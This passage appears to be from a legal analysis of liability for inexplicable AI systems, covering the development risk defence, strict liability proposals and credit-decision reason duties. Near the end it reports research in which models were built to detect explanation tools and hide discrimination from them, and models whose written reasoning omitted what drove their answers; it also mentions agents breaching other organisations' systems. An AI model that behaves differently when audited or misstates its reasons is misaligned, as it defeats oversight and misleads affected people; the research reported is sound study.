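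Two years later the New Jersey Supreme Court decided *Feldman v Lederle*. Carol Ann Feldman had taken a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child, and her teeth were discolored as a result. The manufacturer said that nobody knew of this side effect when it wrote its warnings. This time the court held that a drug maker has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. It held the maker to the standard of an expert in the field and required it to prove that the information had not been available. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. Asbestos companies then complained of unequal treatment, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that the state could deny them a defense it allowed to others.

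Most states now follow a rule like the one in *Feldman* in failure-to-warn cases. A developer sued in one of those states can argue that it didn't know of a danger, but only if an expert who had tested the system properly wouldn't have known either. An expert in medical chatbots would have tried descriptions of a heart attack, so the triage company could not defend itself by saying it never tried them. If a court followed *Beshada*, the company would lose even if the fault had been undetectable.

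### Infected blood and known risks

In the English blood case, suppliers knew that some blood was infected but could not tell which bags were. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products given on or after 1 March 1988. They sued the National Blood Authority and other public bodies under the statute that implemented the 1985 directive, without alleging negligence.

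Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. By 1975 they knew that something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses was infecting patients, but they could not identify it. The American company Chiron announced in May 1988 that it had found the virus, and details of the first screening test followed in spring 1989. Britain began screening all donations in September 1991, which nearly eliminated the problem. When the earliest claimants were infected, nobody had identified the virus and no test for it existed. Some countries used indirect tests, such as measuring a liver enzyme, but these could only suggest an infection.

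The Authority relied on the development risk defense, arguing that the defect had to be discoverable in the particular bag and that no one could have discovered it there before the test existed. The claimants replied that the defense covers only unknown dangers, and that everyone in the field knew some blood carried hepatitis. Burton found the directive's wording inconclusive and relied on its purpose, which was to protect consumers without making producers liable for truly unknown risks. Once a producer knows of a risk, or should know of it from accessible information, it "continues to produce and supply at his own risk". The Authority's obligation to supply hospitals made no difference.

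The Authority also argued that the blood was not defective, because the public could not reasonably expect the impossible. Burton rejected this too, because patients expected clean blood and the doctors who knew of the risk rarely told them. He refused to consider whether the Authority could have avoided the infections, what precautions would have cost, or how useful blood is to society. In his view, the lengthy evidence on what the Authority should have done differently amounted to an inquiry into fault.

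Other courts have disagreed about the defense. Germany's highest civil court also rejected it when a reusable mineral water bottle exploded because of an undetectable crack, since bottlers had long known that such bottles could explode. But an Amsterdam court accepted it for HIV-infected blood because no practical test could then detect the virus in a recently infected donor. In Australia, people who ate oysters contaminated with hepatitis A lost because nobody could have found the virus in those particular oysters, although the Australian statute is worded slightly differently.

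The British government did not appeal against Burton's ruling because it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty (UK Parliament, 2001), so no higher court reviewed it. Burton had refused to consider whether a producer could have avoided the danger when he decided if its product was defective. High Court judges disagreed with that refusal in two later cases about artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018). Their criticism largely does not affect his reading of the development risk defense, but English judgments do not bind courts in the EU, and a German court would be more likely to start from the bottle case.

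### How closely a language model resembles infected blood

Like the Authority, the triage company knows that some of what it supplies will be dangerous, cannot tell in advance which parts, and keeps supplying it. The company has less excuse than the Authority because nobody obliges it to sell a chatbot.

But each bag of blood was a separate product, whereas here the product is the assistant, not each answer it gives, and every copy of the assistant is the same. The Authority's lawyers had argued that all the bags were equally defective or equally sound, because they all carried the same risk. Burton called this "a very philosophical approach", since about 99 bags in 100 would harm nobody. The argument is literally true of the assistant, because every copy, given the man's conversation, answers wrongly about 4 times in 1,000.

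This makes the development risk defense weaker for the company than it was for the Authority. The Authority could argue that no one could have found the virus in the bag, but the triage company can test the product that injured the man, and testing reveals its dangerous tendency. One patient's successful claim could also help later claimants. Under recital 30 of the 2024 directive, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and copies of a model are as uniform as any series can be.

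The same difference also makes it harder to show that the assistant is defective. Burton could compare an infected bag with the clean ones. He wrote that when every unit shares the harmful characteristic, a court has to compare the product with others on the market and decide how much safety the public may expect. The man's lawyer would have to compare the assistant with other triage services, including telephone nurses, and those services make mistakes too.

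Transfusion patients in 1988 did not know of the risk, whereas most people who use a chatbot in 2026 have heard that it can be wrong. Burton accepted that a risk may not make a product defective if the public fully knows of it and accepts it, as with alcohol. But users of a triage service do not have that kind of knowledge, because having heard that chatbots invent quotations is not the same as accepting a 0.4 percent chance of being told to rest during a heart attack.

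The comparison is weakest in how specific the known risk was. Hepatitis was a particular disease with familiar effects, while "models err unpredictably" describes no particular failure. If that general knowledge made every AI error a known risk, no AI developer could ever use the development risk defence, yet legislators kept the defence in a directive they rewrote partly because of AI. Drug companies know that new medicines may have side effects nobody has seen, but this does not make each side effect a known risk before anyone reports it. A court might still read recital 32, on products able to develop unexpected behavior, as settling the question against developers.

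A better test is probably whether people in the field knew of this *kind* of failure. Missed emergencies are the obvious danger of a triage service, so the company would lose. A developer would have had a better case if its chatbot had drawn a user into delusions before anyone had described that danger. Burton thought an unknown problem of this sort could qualify for the defense once. After accessible reports of it appeared, the next developer to plead ignorance would fail.

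### Unavoidably unsafe products

American law is more lenient toward a company that knows of a risk it cannot remove. The main source is comment k to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. It covers products that are worth having even though nobody can yet make them safe for their ordinary use. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but prevented a disease that is almost always fatal. If the maker prepares such a product properly and gives adequate warnings, the product is not defective, and the maker is not strictly liable for the injuries it still causes.

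Courts have applied comment k mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. Some courts protect all prescription drugs, while others, including the court in *Feldman*, decide product by product. Nearly every state also has a statute that shields blood suppliers from strict liability, so most of the English claimants would probably have lost in the United States.

An AI developer could argue that language models fit the description, since they do a great deal of good and nobody can build one that never makes mistakes. But comment k covers only dangers that the maker cannot remove from the product, and the triage company could remove most of this danger with the emergency-care rule for chest pain. Similarly, under New Jersey's statute, as explained in the New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-4*, a maker is not liable for a product's design if no practical and technically feasible alternative would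 have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The chest pain rule looks like such an alternative, unless needless hospital visits would make the service useless.

The warning requirement is another obstacle. A vaccine's warning names the reaction and often gives its frequency, and a doctor usually reads it. A general notice about AI mistakes includes neither the specific error nor its frequency. To come close to the vaccine maker's position, the triage company would have to tell patients that the assistant sometimes misses heart attacks, which is hard to include in a service for people with chest pain.

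### The plea that the system acted on its own

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the law as narrow but targeted. It covers a hospital that uses a triage assistant as well as the company that built the assistant.

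Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains, so the law does not by itself make anyone liable. Business groups had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, so the final text preserves every other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. Senators clarified these points on September 2, 2025, according to the California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316* (2025).

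If the triage case arose in California, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the model had recommended rest autonomously. It could still dispute causation, or argue that the man's doctor had told him to ignore such pains or that the larger developer had changed the underlying model without notice. It could also argue that the harm was unforeseeable, though that argument is weak for a triage service.

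The law bars a defendant from arguing that "the model did this by itself" but allows the argument that "nobody could have predicted that the model would do this." This distinction may be hard to apply because the same testimony can support both arguments. A judge could admit the testimony on foreseeability and instruct the jury not to treat the model's independence as an excuse. The practical effect may be small, because the committee knew of no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the barred argument.

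In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page linked from the same answer said that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but did not receive the reduced fare.

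The tribunal called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. News reports, and later the California committee, said the airline had claimed that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". Those words are the tribunal's summary of what the argument amounted to.

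*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court, and Air Canada defended itself badly, not even telling the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had. The tribunal did not need that information to hold the airline responsible for the chatbot's wrong statement. It did not ask how the software had produced the statement, and it would have had no reason to decide differently if the airline had said it could not explain it.

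### When an admission of ignorance helps

A developer's public statements about what it does not know can help or hurt its defense, depending on what it said and when. Suppose the triage company had published one of the following statements before the man's injury.

| Statement | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "We cannot explain why our model gives a particular answer." | Little. The development risk defense depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not on its cause. |
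| "Our assistant sometimes gives dangerous advice, and we cannot predict when." | Harmful. It shows that the company knew of the risk and sold the assistant anyway. |
| "No known test finds faults that only certain rare phrases trigger. We tried these methods with an outside laboratory." | Helpful, if a fault of that kind caused the injury and other experts agree. |
| "In our tests, the assistant told 4 in 1,000 heart attack patients to rest." | Fatal to the development risk defense, but it may count as a real warning. |

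Amodei's admission about unintended harmful actions is closest to the statement that the company cannot predict dangerous advice. A developer could try to use it as evidence of the limits of science in April 2025, but a chief executive's opinion would carry little weight because the European test is objective. A survey by independent researchers, such as the one by Barez and colleagues, would be better evidence of what nobody could do. Even that would help only if ordinary testing could not reveal the defect.

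The triage company cannot meet that condition. If it ran its 1,000 replays before the man's injury, it knew about the fault. If it ran them only afterwards, they show that it could have found the fault earlier in the same way. Its remaining argument is that an assistant with this error rate is as safe as the public may expect, which requires evidence of how often nurses and competing services miss the same symptoms.

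## Strict liability for activities that care cannot make safe

For a small group of activities, American courts make defendants pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution and sold nothing defective. In the standard example, blasting, a neighbor whose roof is hit by a rock from a construction crew's dynamite does not have to show that the crew did anything wrong. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. His argument depends heavily on developers being unable to explain their systems, so under this approach that inability helps the people they have injured.

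### The rule for abnormally dangerous activities

The doctrine grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. Its rationale is that anyone who creates an abnormal risk for their own purposes should pay for any harm that results. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors that courts weigh to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

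| Factor | Blasting near houses |
|---|---|
| How high the risk of some harm is | High: debris and shock waves can reach the neighbors |
| How great the harm is likely to be | Great: a blast can kill people and wreck buildings |
| Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk | No: nobody can fully control where the debris lands |
| Whether the activity is uncommon | Yes: few people blast |
| Whether the place is unsuitable | Yes: people live nearby |
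| Whether the dangers outweigh the value to the community | Usually not: cities need tunnels and foundations |

An activity can qualify without meeting all six factors, but meeting just one is not normally enough. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) explains that most courts first ask whether reasonable care can make the activity safe. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful people can prevent such leaks and negligence law gives them a reason to.

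Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* has a shorter test with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved uses reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but driving is in common usage, so injured pedestrians generally have to prove negligence.

### The argument for including advanced AI

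Weil and Henson differ in detail, but their case fits the shorter test and has three premises:

1. Developing and releasing the most capable AI systems creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm.
2. Reasonable care cannot remove that risk, because developers do not understand the systems well enough.
3. The activity is not in common usage.

Developers have supplied some of the evidence for the first premise. Four nonprofits sued the leading AI companies in November. Their complaint quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also calls the companies' systems "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand". The suit seeks a court order under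 California's unfair competition law, so it will not test the rule on abnormally dangerous activities.

The second premise, that care cannot make the activity safe, depends on developers being unable to explain their systems. Blasters understand explosives well, but some risk remains because they cannot control every rock. With AI, risk remains because developers cannot inspect a model, find its dangerous tendencies and remove them. If they could, careful developers would do so, and courts could leave the remaining risk to negligence law, as Posner did with the railroad car. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accordingly limits its proposal to systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties". Developers' ignorance makes it hard to name a missing precaution in a negligence suit, but under strict liability it is a reason to make them pay. The premise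 would weaken if interpretability research succeeded.

The premise does not hold for every system that nobody can explain. The triage company could prevent most of the harm with its rule for chest pain, without learning anything about its model. The premise is more plausible for a general-purpose agent, whose developer cannot list the dangerous situations in advance and write a rule for each.

Henson's main example has a similar weakness. Hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care, and a 2019 study found that it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. The program predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it, and less money had been spent on Black patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed what it predicted, the measured bias fell by 84 percent. Henson treats the remaining 16 percent as a risk that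 care cannot remove, but people had found the cause and corrected most of the problem, which is what negligence law is meant to encourage. Her other example is better, because researchers found that some models can identify a patient's race from X-rays but could not work out how.

Even by Henson's count, the hospital program meets only three of the six factors. She would drop common usage and location, and add the inability to foresee an activity's harms even with reasonable care, which could be enough by itself for strict liability. Her new factor seems to conflict with section 20, which requires a *foreseeable* risk. Both can apply only if the developer can foresee the kind of harm but not the particular failure. For example, a company that trains an agent to find security holes can foresee that the agent may break into somebody's computers, but not whose or when.

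### Sellers, common usage and dangerous capabilities

Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept the argument. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a handgun maker because the danger came from misuse of the gun. Section 20 also weakens the argument because it concerns the risk that remains when *everyone* takes care, and an attack on a hospital by a criminal using a chatbot fits that description poorly.

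This objection is much weaker when the developer runs the model itself. OpenAI was using, not selling, the agents that broke into other organizations' systems in July 2026. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches and notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize its part in one of them. Porcaro sees a different obstacle because courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that threaten injury or property damage, and these breaches exposed data.

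Whether an activity is in common usage depends largely on how a court describes it. Vast numbers of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Training may still count as common usage, because the commentary to section 20 treats electricity transmission as common even if one company owns all the wires in town. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If these capabilities do spread, strict liability would stop applying just as more developers began to create the danger. That is a good reason for a legislature to drop the common usage requirement, but a judge applying section 20 could not ignore the requirement.

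Ramakrishnan's third difficulty is deciding what strict liability should cover. Applying it to all misuse would be absurd, since it would cover a model that taught someone programming skills he later used to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A narrower rule might cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated software, or only in simple software, would too. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, and Ramakrishnan thinks courts could weigh that more openly under negligence law.

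### Benefits that the developer does not receive

His most general objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, although it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $5 million a year to users, but the company earns only $100,000 a year from them. Although the company takes reasonable care, the answers also cause injuries costing $1 million a year. Under strict liability, the company would lose $900,000 a year, so it would make the chatbot refuse these questions, even though the answers do $4 million more good than harm. Under negligence law, the company would owe nothing because it took reasonable care, so it would let the chatbot keep answering.

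Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the company's decision. If the company received $50 million a year for developing useful AI, it would get the money whether or not the chatbot answered questions about doses, and it would still save $900,000 by refusing. To change the decision, the subsidy would have to depend on the chatbot answering those questions. Someone would have to put a value on those answers and on thousands of other uses, and Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to set up such a scheme.

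The objection seems right for everyday uses. But negligence law leaves the injured users to bear a $1 million loss so that others can have useful answers, and the blasting rule exists to prevent that kind of outcome. The objection is also weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because a company would have little reason to withhold ordinary medical information to avoid liability for a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people.

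### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Catastrophes raise another problem because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three levels of protection. For each level, the table shows the cost of protection plus the expected harm, first counting only the damage the company could pay for and then counting all of it.

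| Protection | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Comprehensive protection is best for society, but under strict liability the company would buy only the basic level. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a better incentive, because taking more care might persuade a jury to let it keep its assets. His numbers support this only in part. If juries accepted advanced protection as reasonable care, the company would buy it, because it would cost $50 million, compared with an expected $60 million for buying basic protection and risking a lawsuit. But Hand's formula would require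 comprehensive protection, which costs $150 million more than advanced protection and prevents another $800 million in expected harm. If the company expected juries to require that level, it would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to buy basic protection and risk losing a lawsuit.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay some damages for catastrophic risk before any catastrophe occurs. If a weakness in a model causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, and the same weakness could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

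| | Smaller accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm | $100 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $100 million |

A $20 million precaution would halve the chances of both accidents, preventing $50.5 million in expected harm. If the developer expects to pay only for the smaller accident, the precaution would save it just $500,000, so it will not take it. To charge the developer for the catastrophic risk as well, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $10 billion costs $100 million on average. The precaution would then save the developer $50.5 million.

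American law would have to change a good deal to allow this. A careful developer's conduct might not be outrageous or reckless enough for punitive damages. The award in the example is also 100 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional.

The proposal also requires knowledge that is hard to get when developers cannot explain their system's behavior. A developer might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing accidents while doing little about the catastrophe. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. But if nobody can say why the model caused the smaller accident, it will be hard to show that the same precautions would prevent the larger one. The jury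 would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

Insurance could make more money available. Henson's proposal follows the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which each nuclear plant operator buys its own coverage and all operators contribute, up to a limit, if an accident costs more than that coverage. Weil would require coverage that increases with an AI model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Either scheme would help with accidents costing billions of dollars, but neither could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

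### Proposals, but no adopted rule

As of December 2026, no American court or legislature appears to have declared AI development abnormally dangerous. Porcaro wrote in July that someone would eventually try the argument in court. The European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems in 2020, but the European Commission did not propose it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill published in July, would adopt the rule by statute. It would make the largest developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers could not use the model's unexpected behavior as a defense. The bill avoids several of Ramakrishnan's objections because it expressly covers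 release, has no common usage test, and bases its main threshold on the size of the harm. But it does not require insurance, so victims of the worst accidents might win their case and still collect little because the company is bankrupt.

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is "locked inside" developers' laboratories. Inexplicability supports the bill better than this secrecy does, because a court can order developers to hand over evidence but cannot make them explain behavior they do not understand.

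The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) proposes a different kind of strict liability. A developer would be liable, however careful it had been, when its system did something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a person did it. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the system had met the standard of care for people doing the same job. The triage patient would have a good claim, since a nurse who gave the same advice would probably be negligent. He would not need to explain the model or show that developing it was abnormally dangerous.

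The technology industry group TechNet opposed the bill. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the group, called the bill's approach unprecedented and said strict liability was for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. On March 26 a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study, BillTrack50 reports. A Senate committee had done the same with a similar bill a year earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025).

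## The duty to give reasons for decisions about individuals

To win compensation for negligence, a defective product or a dangerous activity, people must show that they suffered harm. Other laws require lenders, and sometimes other companies and public bodies, to tell people the reasons for important decisions about them. A lender that turns down an applicant and cannot give its reasons breaks such a law even if the refusal was right. But most of these laws require much less than an account of what happened inside the model, so a lender that cannot explain its model may still be able to comply.

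### The adverse action notice

The main American example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. A lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing loan must give the applicant a statement of reasons, usually called an adverse action notice. Under *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021), the Act's text in the U.S. Code, the statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken", with no exception for lenders that do not know their reasons.

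Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out some easy answers. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "our model rated you too low" is not a reason. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately "the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that has been responsible for the regulation since 2011.)

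Under the same commentary, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The lender therefore does not have to trace the calculation inside a neural network, but it must know which of the applicant's details counted most against her.

An applicant who gets no proper notice can sue for her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal fees. If the lender was right to refuse her, her actual losses may be close to nothing, and the punitive damages and fees make the claim worth bringing. Regulation B excuses inadvertent clerical and electronic errors by lenders that have reasonable procedures to avoid them. A lender that chose a model it could not explain would find it hard to argue that the defective notice was inadvertent.

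### Circular 2022-03 and its withdrawal

The CFPB was at first relaxed about complex models. In an earlier post for lenders, *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, it stressed that the rules were flexible and expected the industry to develop more tools for explaining AI decisions.

The CFPB took a stricter position in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defense. An endnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret.

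A second circular, in 2023, was about vague reasons. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be a specific enough reason, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The lender would probably have to name the type of business or goods that led to the cut.

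The agency withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents on May 12, 2025. The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), explained that the agency wanted to issue guidance only where this would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. The agency said that much of its guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but did not specifically criticize the 2022 circular. It also called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

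The duty to give reasons comes from statute, so an agency cannot remove it by withdrawing its guidance. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the section on notices.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | What it means for an inexplicable model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | The lender must give specific reasons, with no exception for complexity |
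| Regulation B, section 1002.9, and its official commentary | In force | The reasons must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored |
| Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Lenders can no longer be sure how the agency would treat approximate explanations |

A lender that cannot state its reasons therefore breaks the same law as in 2022, though the CFPB is less likely to act against it. Applicants can still sue, and other federal and state authorities can take action. The withdrawal probably matters most for lenders that give reasons produced by a post-hoc method nobody has checked. These lenders can now argue that a reasonable approximation is accurate enough, and a court would have to decide this from the statute, the regulation and its commentary.

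The amendments of April 2026 may also make the notice more important. Regulation B previously recognized an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that put one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this test. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race, intending to favor or disfavor people on that basis. Fair housing and community groups have sued but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The rule took effect on July 21, and the parties will file briefs until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

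While the amended rule is in force, a lender that cannot explain its model will have trouble writing the required notices but may find it easier to defend against a discrimination claim. An applicant could previously begin such a claim by comparing approval rates, without examining the model. She now needs evidence of intent, which she is unlikely to find in a neural network's weights.

### One refusal explained three ways

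Suppose a woman with an income of $38,000 applies for a loan. She owes 70 percent of the limits on her credit cards, has two years of credit history, and has never missed a payment. The lender uses an interpretable, points-based scoring model and requires 200 points for approval.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 62 |
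| Card balances | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 50 | 70 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 47 | 58 |
| Total | 165 | 202 | 250 |

The CFPB commentary lets the lender identify the factors on which she fell furthest below either average. Compared with applicants who just passed, she lost 25 points on card balances, 15 on credit history and 10 on income. Compared with all applicants, she lost 35 on credit history, 30 on card balances and 22 on income. The main reason for the refusal is therefore her card balances under the first method and her short credit history under the second. A notice that listed all three factors would be safe under both. So even a model that anyone can follow does not always have one correct list of reasons. Here, though, anyone can check the arithmetic, and the points in the table did produce the refusal.

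Suppose the lender uses a neural network instead. The network estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 8 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the network uses only income and card balances.

A feature-attribution method divides the estimate among the inputs. SHAP, a popular one, compares the applicant with a reference, here a typical approved applicant who earns $52,000 and owes 30 percent of her credit limits. The lender runs the network on each combination of the two women's details.

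| Income | Card balances | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | 30% | 4% |
| $38,000 | 30% | 6% |
| $52,000 | 70% | 7.5% |
| $38,000 | 70% | 12% |

The applicant's estimate is 8 percentage points above the reference. Switching from the reference income to hers adds 2 points if done first and 4.5 if done second, for an average of 3.25. Switching to her card balances adds 3.5 points if done first and 6 if done second, for an average of 4.75. Card balances are therefore the main reason under this method.

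A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, and software usually looks for the smallest such change. Suppose the network's estimate drops sharply just above $40,000 of income. An income of $41,000 with the same card balances would have lowered the estimate to 7.9 percent. At her current income, she would have had to cut her balances from 70 to 40 percent of her limits to be approved. An 8 percent raise is a much smaller change, so the lender tells her, "With an income of $41,000 you would have been approved."

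One explanation points to her card balances and the other to her income, and both are correct. Attribution measures how much each detail separates her from the reference applicant, while the counterfactual measures how close she was to approval. A different attribution method, such as LIME, might also have pointed to income. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for people who closely resemble her, so it could pick up the sharp drop near $40,000. None of these methods shows how the network computed the 12 percent.

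This gives the lender some room to choose its reasons. A lender that would rather tell people they earn too little than that they owe too much can look for a method that produces that reason, and a customer who receives only the result cannot tell that it did so.

### How far post-hoc reasons can be trusted

Disagreements like this also occur with real models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared several popular explanation methods and found that the methods often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered the problem in their own work, and few had a principled way to choose between the answers.

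Post-hoc explanations can also be false. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated, including one that predicted reoffending from race alone. LIME and SHAP explain a model by feeding it artificial cases, so the researchers trained their models to recognize such cases and make non-discriminatory predictions for them. The tools then often named an irrelevant input as the main reason, although LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. This is weak evidence about how often real notices are wrong, because an ordinary lender is not trying to fool its own software, but it shows that a regulator cannot rely on such a tool to catch a lender that wants to cheat.

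A lender can check an explanation without understanding the network. If the notice gives card balances as the reason, the lender can change the balances, leave everything else the same, and see how far the estimate falls. This takes little computation with a few dozen inputs. It is harder when inputs are correlated, as income and rent usually are, because changing only one may produce a combination that few real people have, and the network's estimate for that combination tells the lender little.

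Language models raise a more difficult problem. If a small lender asks a chatbot to decide each application and give reasons, those reasons may not be what produced the decision, as with the written reasoning in the triage log. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models practice questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but a lender would need its own evidence that a newer one reports its reasons more accurately.

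Regulation B fits this case awkwardly. Any system that fails the regulation's statistical test for credit scoring counts as "judgmental", and the reasons given must then relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but here no person made the decision. A court might accept the chatbot's stated reasons as it would accept a loan officer's, which may also be mistaken. But the lender can delete the supposed reason from the application and run it through the chatbot again, which it cannot do with a loan officer. A court could reasonably expect the lender to have tried this test.

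### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and covers much more than credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. When such a decision is made, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

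Companies could once avoid both articles by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay, and banks decide whether to lend. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. It described its methods in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, claiming a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court saw that she might then be unable to get the information from either company, because the bank did not have it and SCHUFA would not owe it to her.

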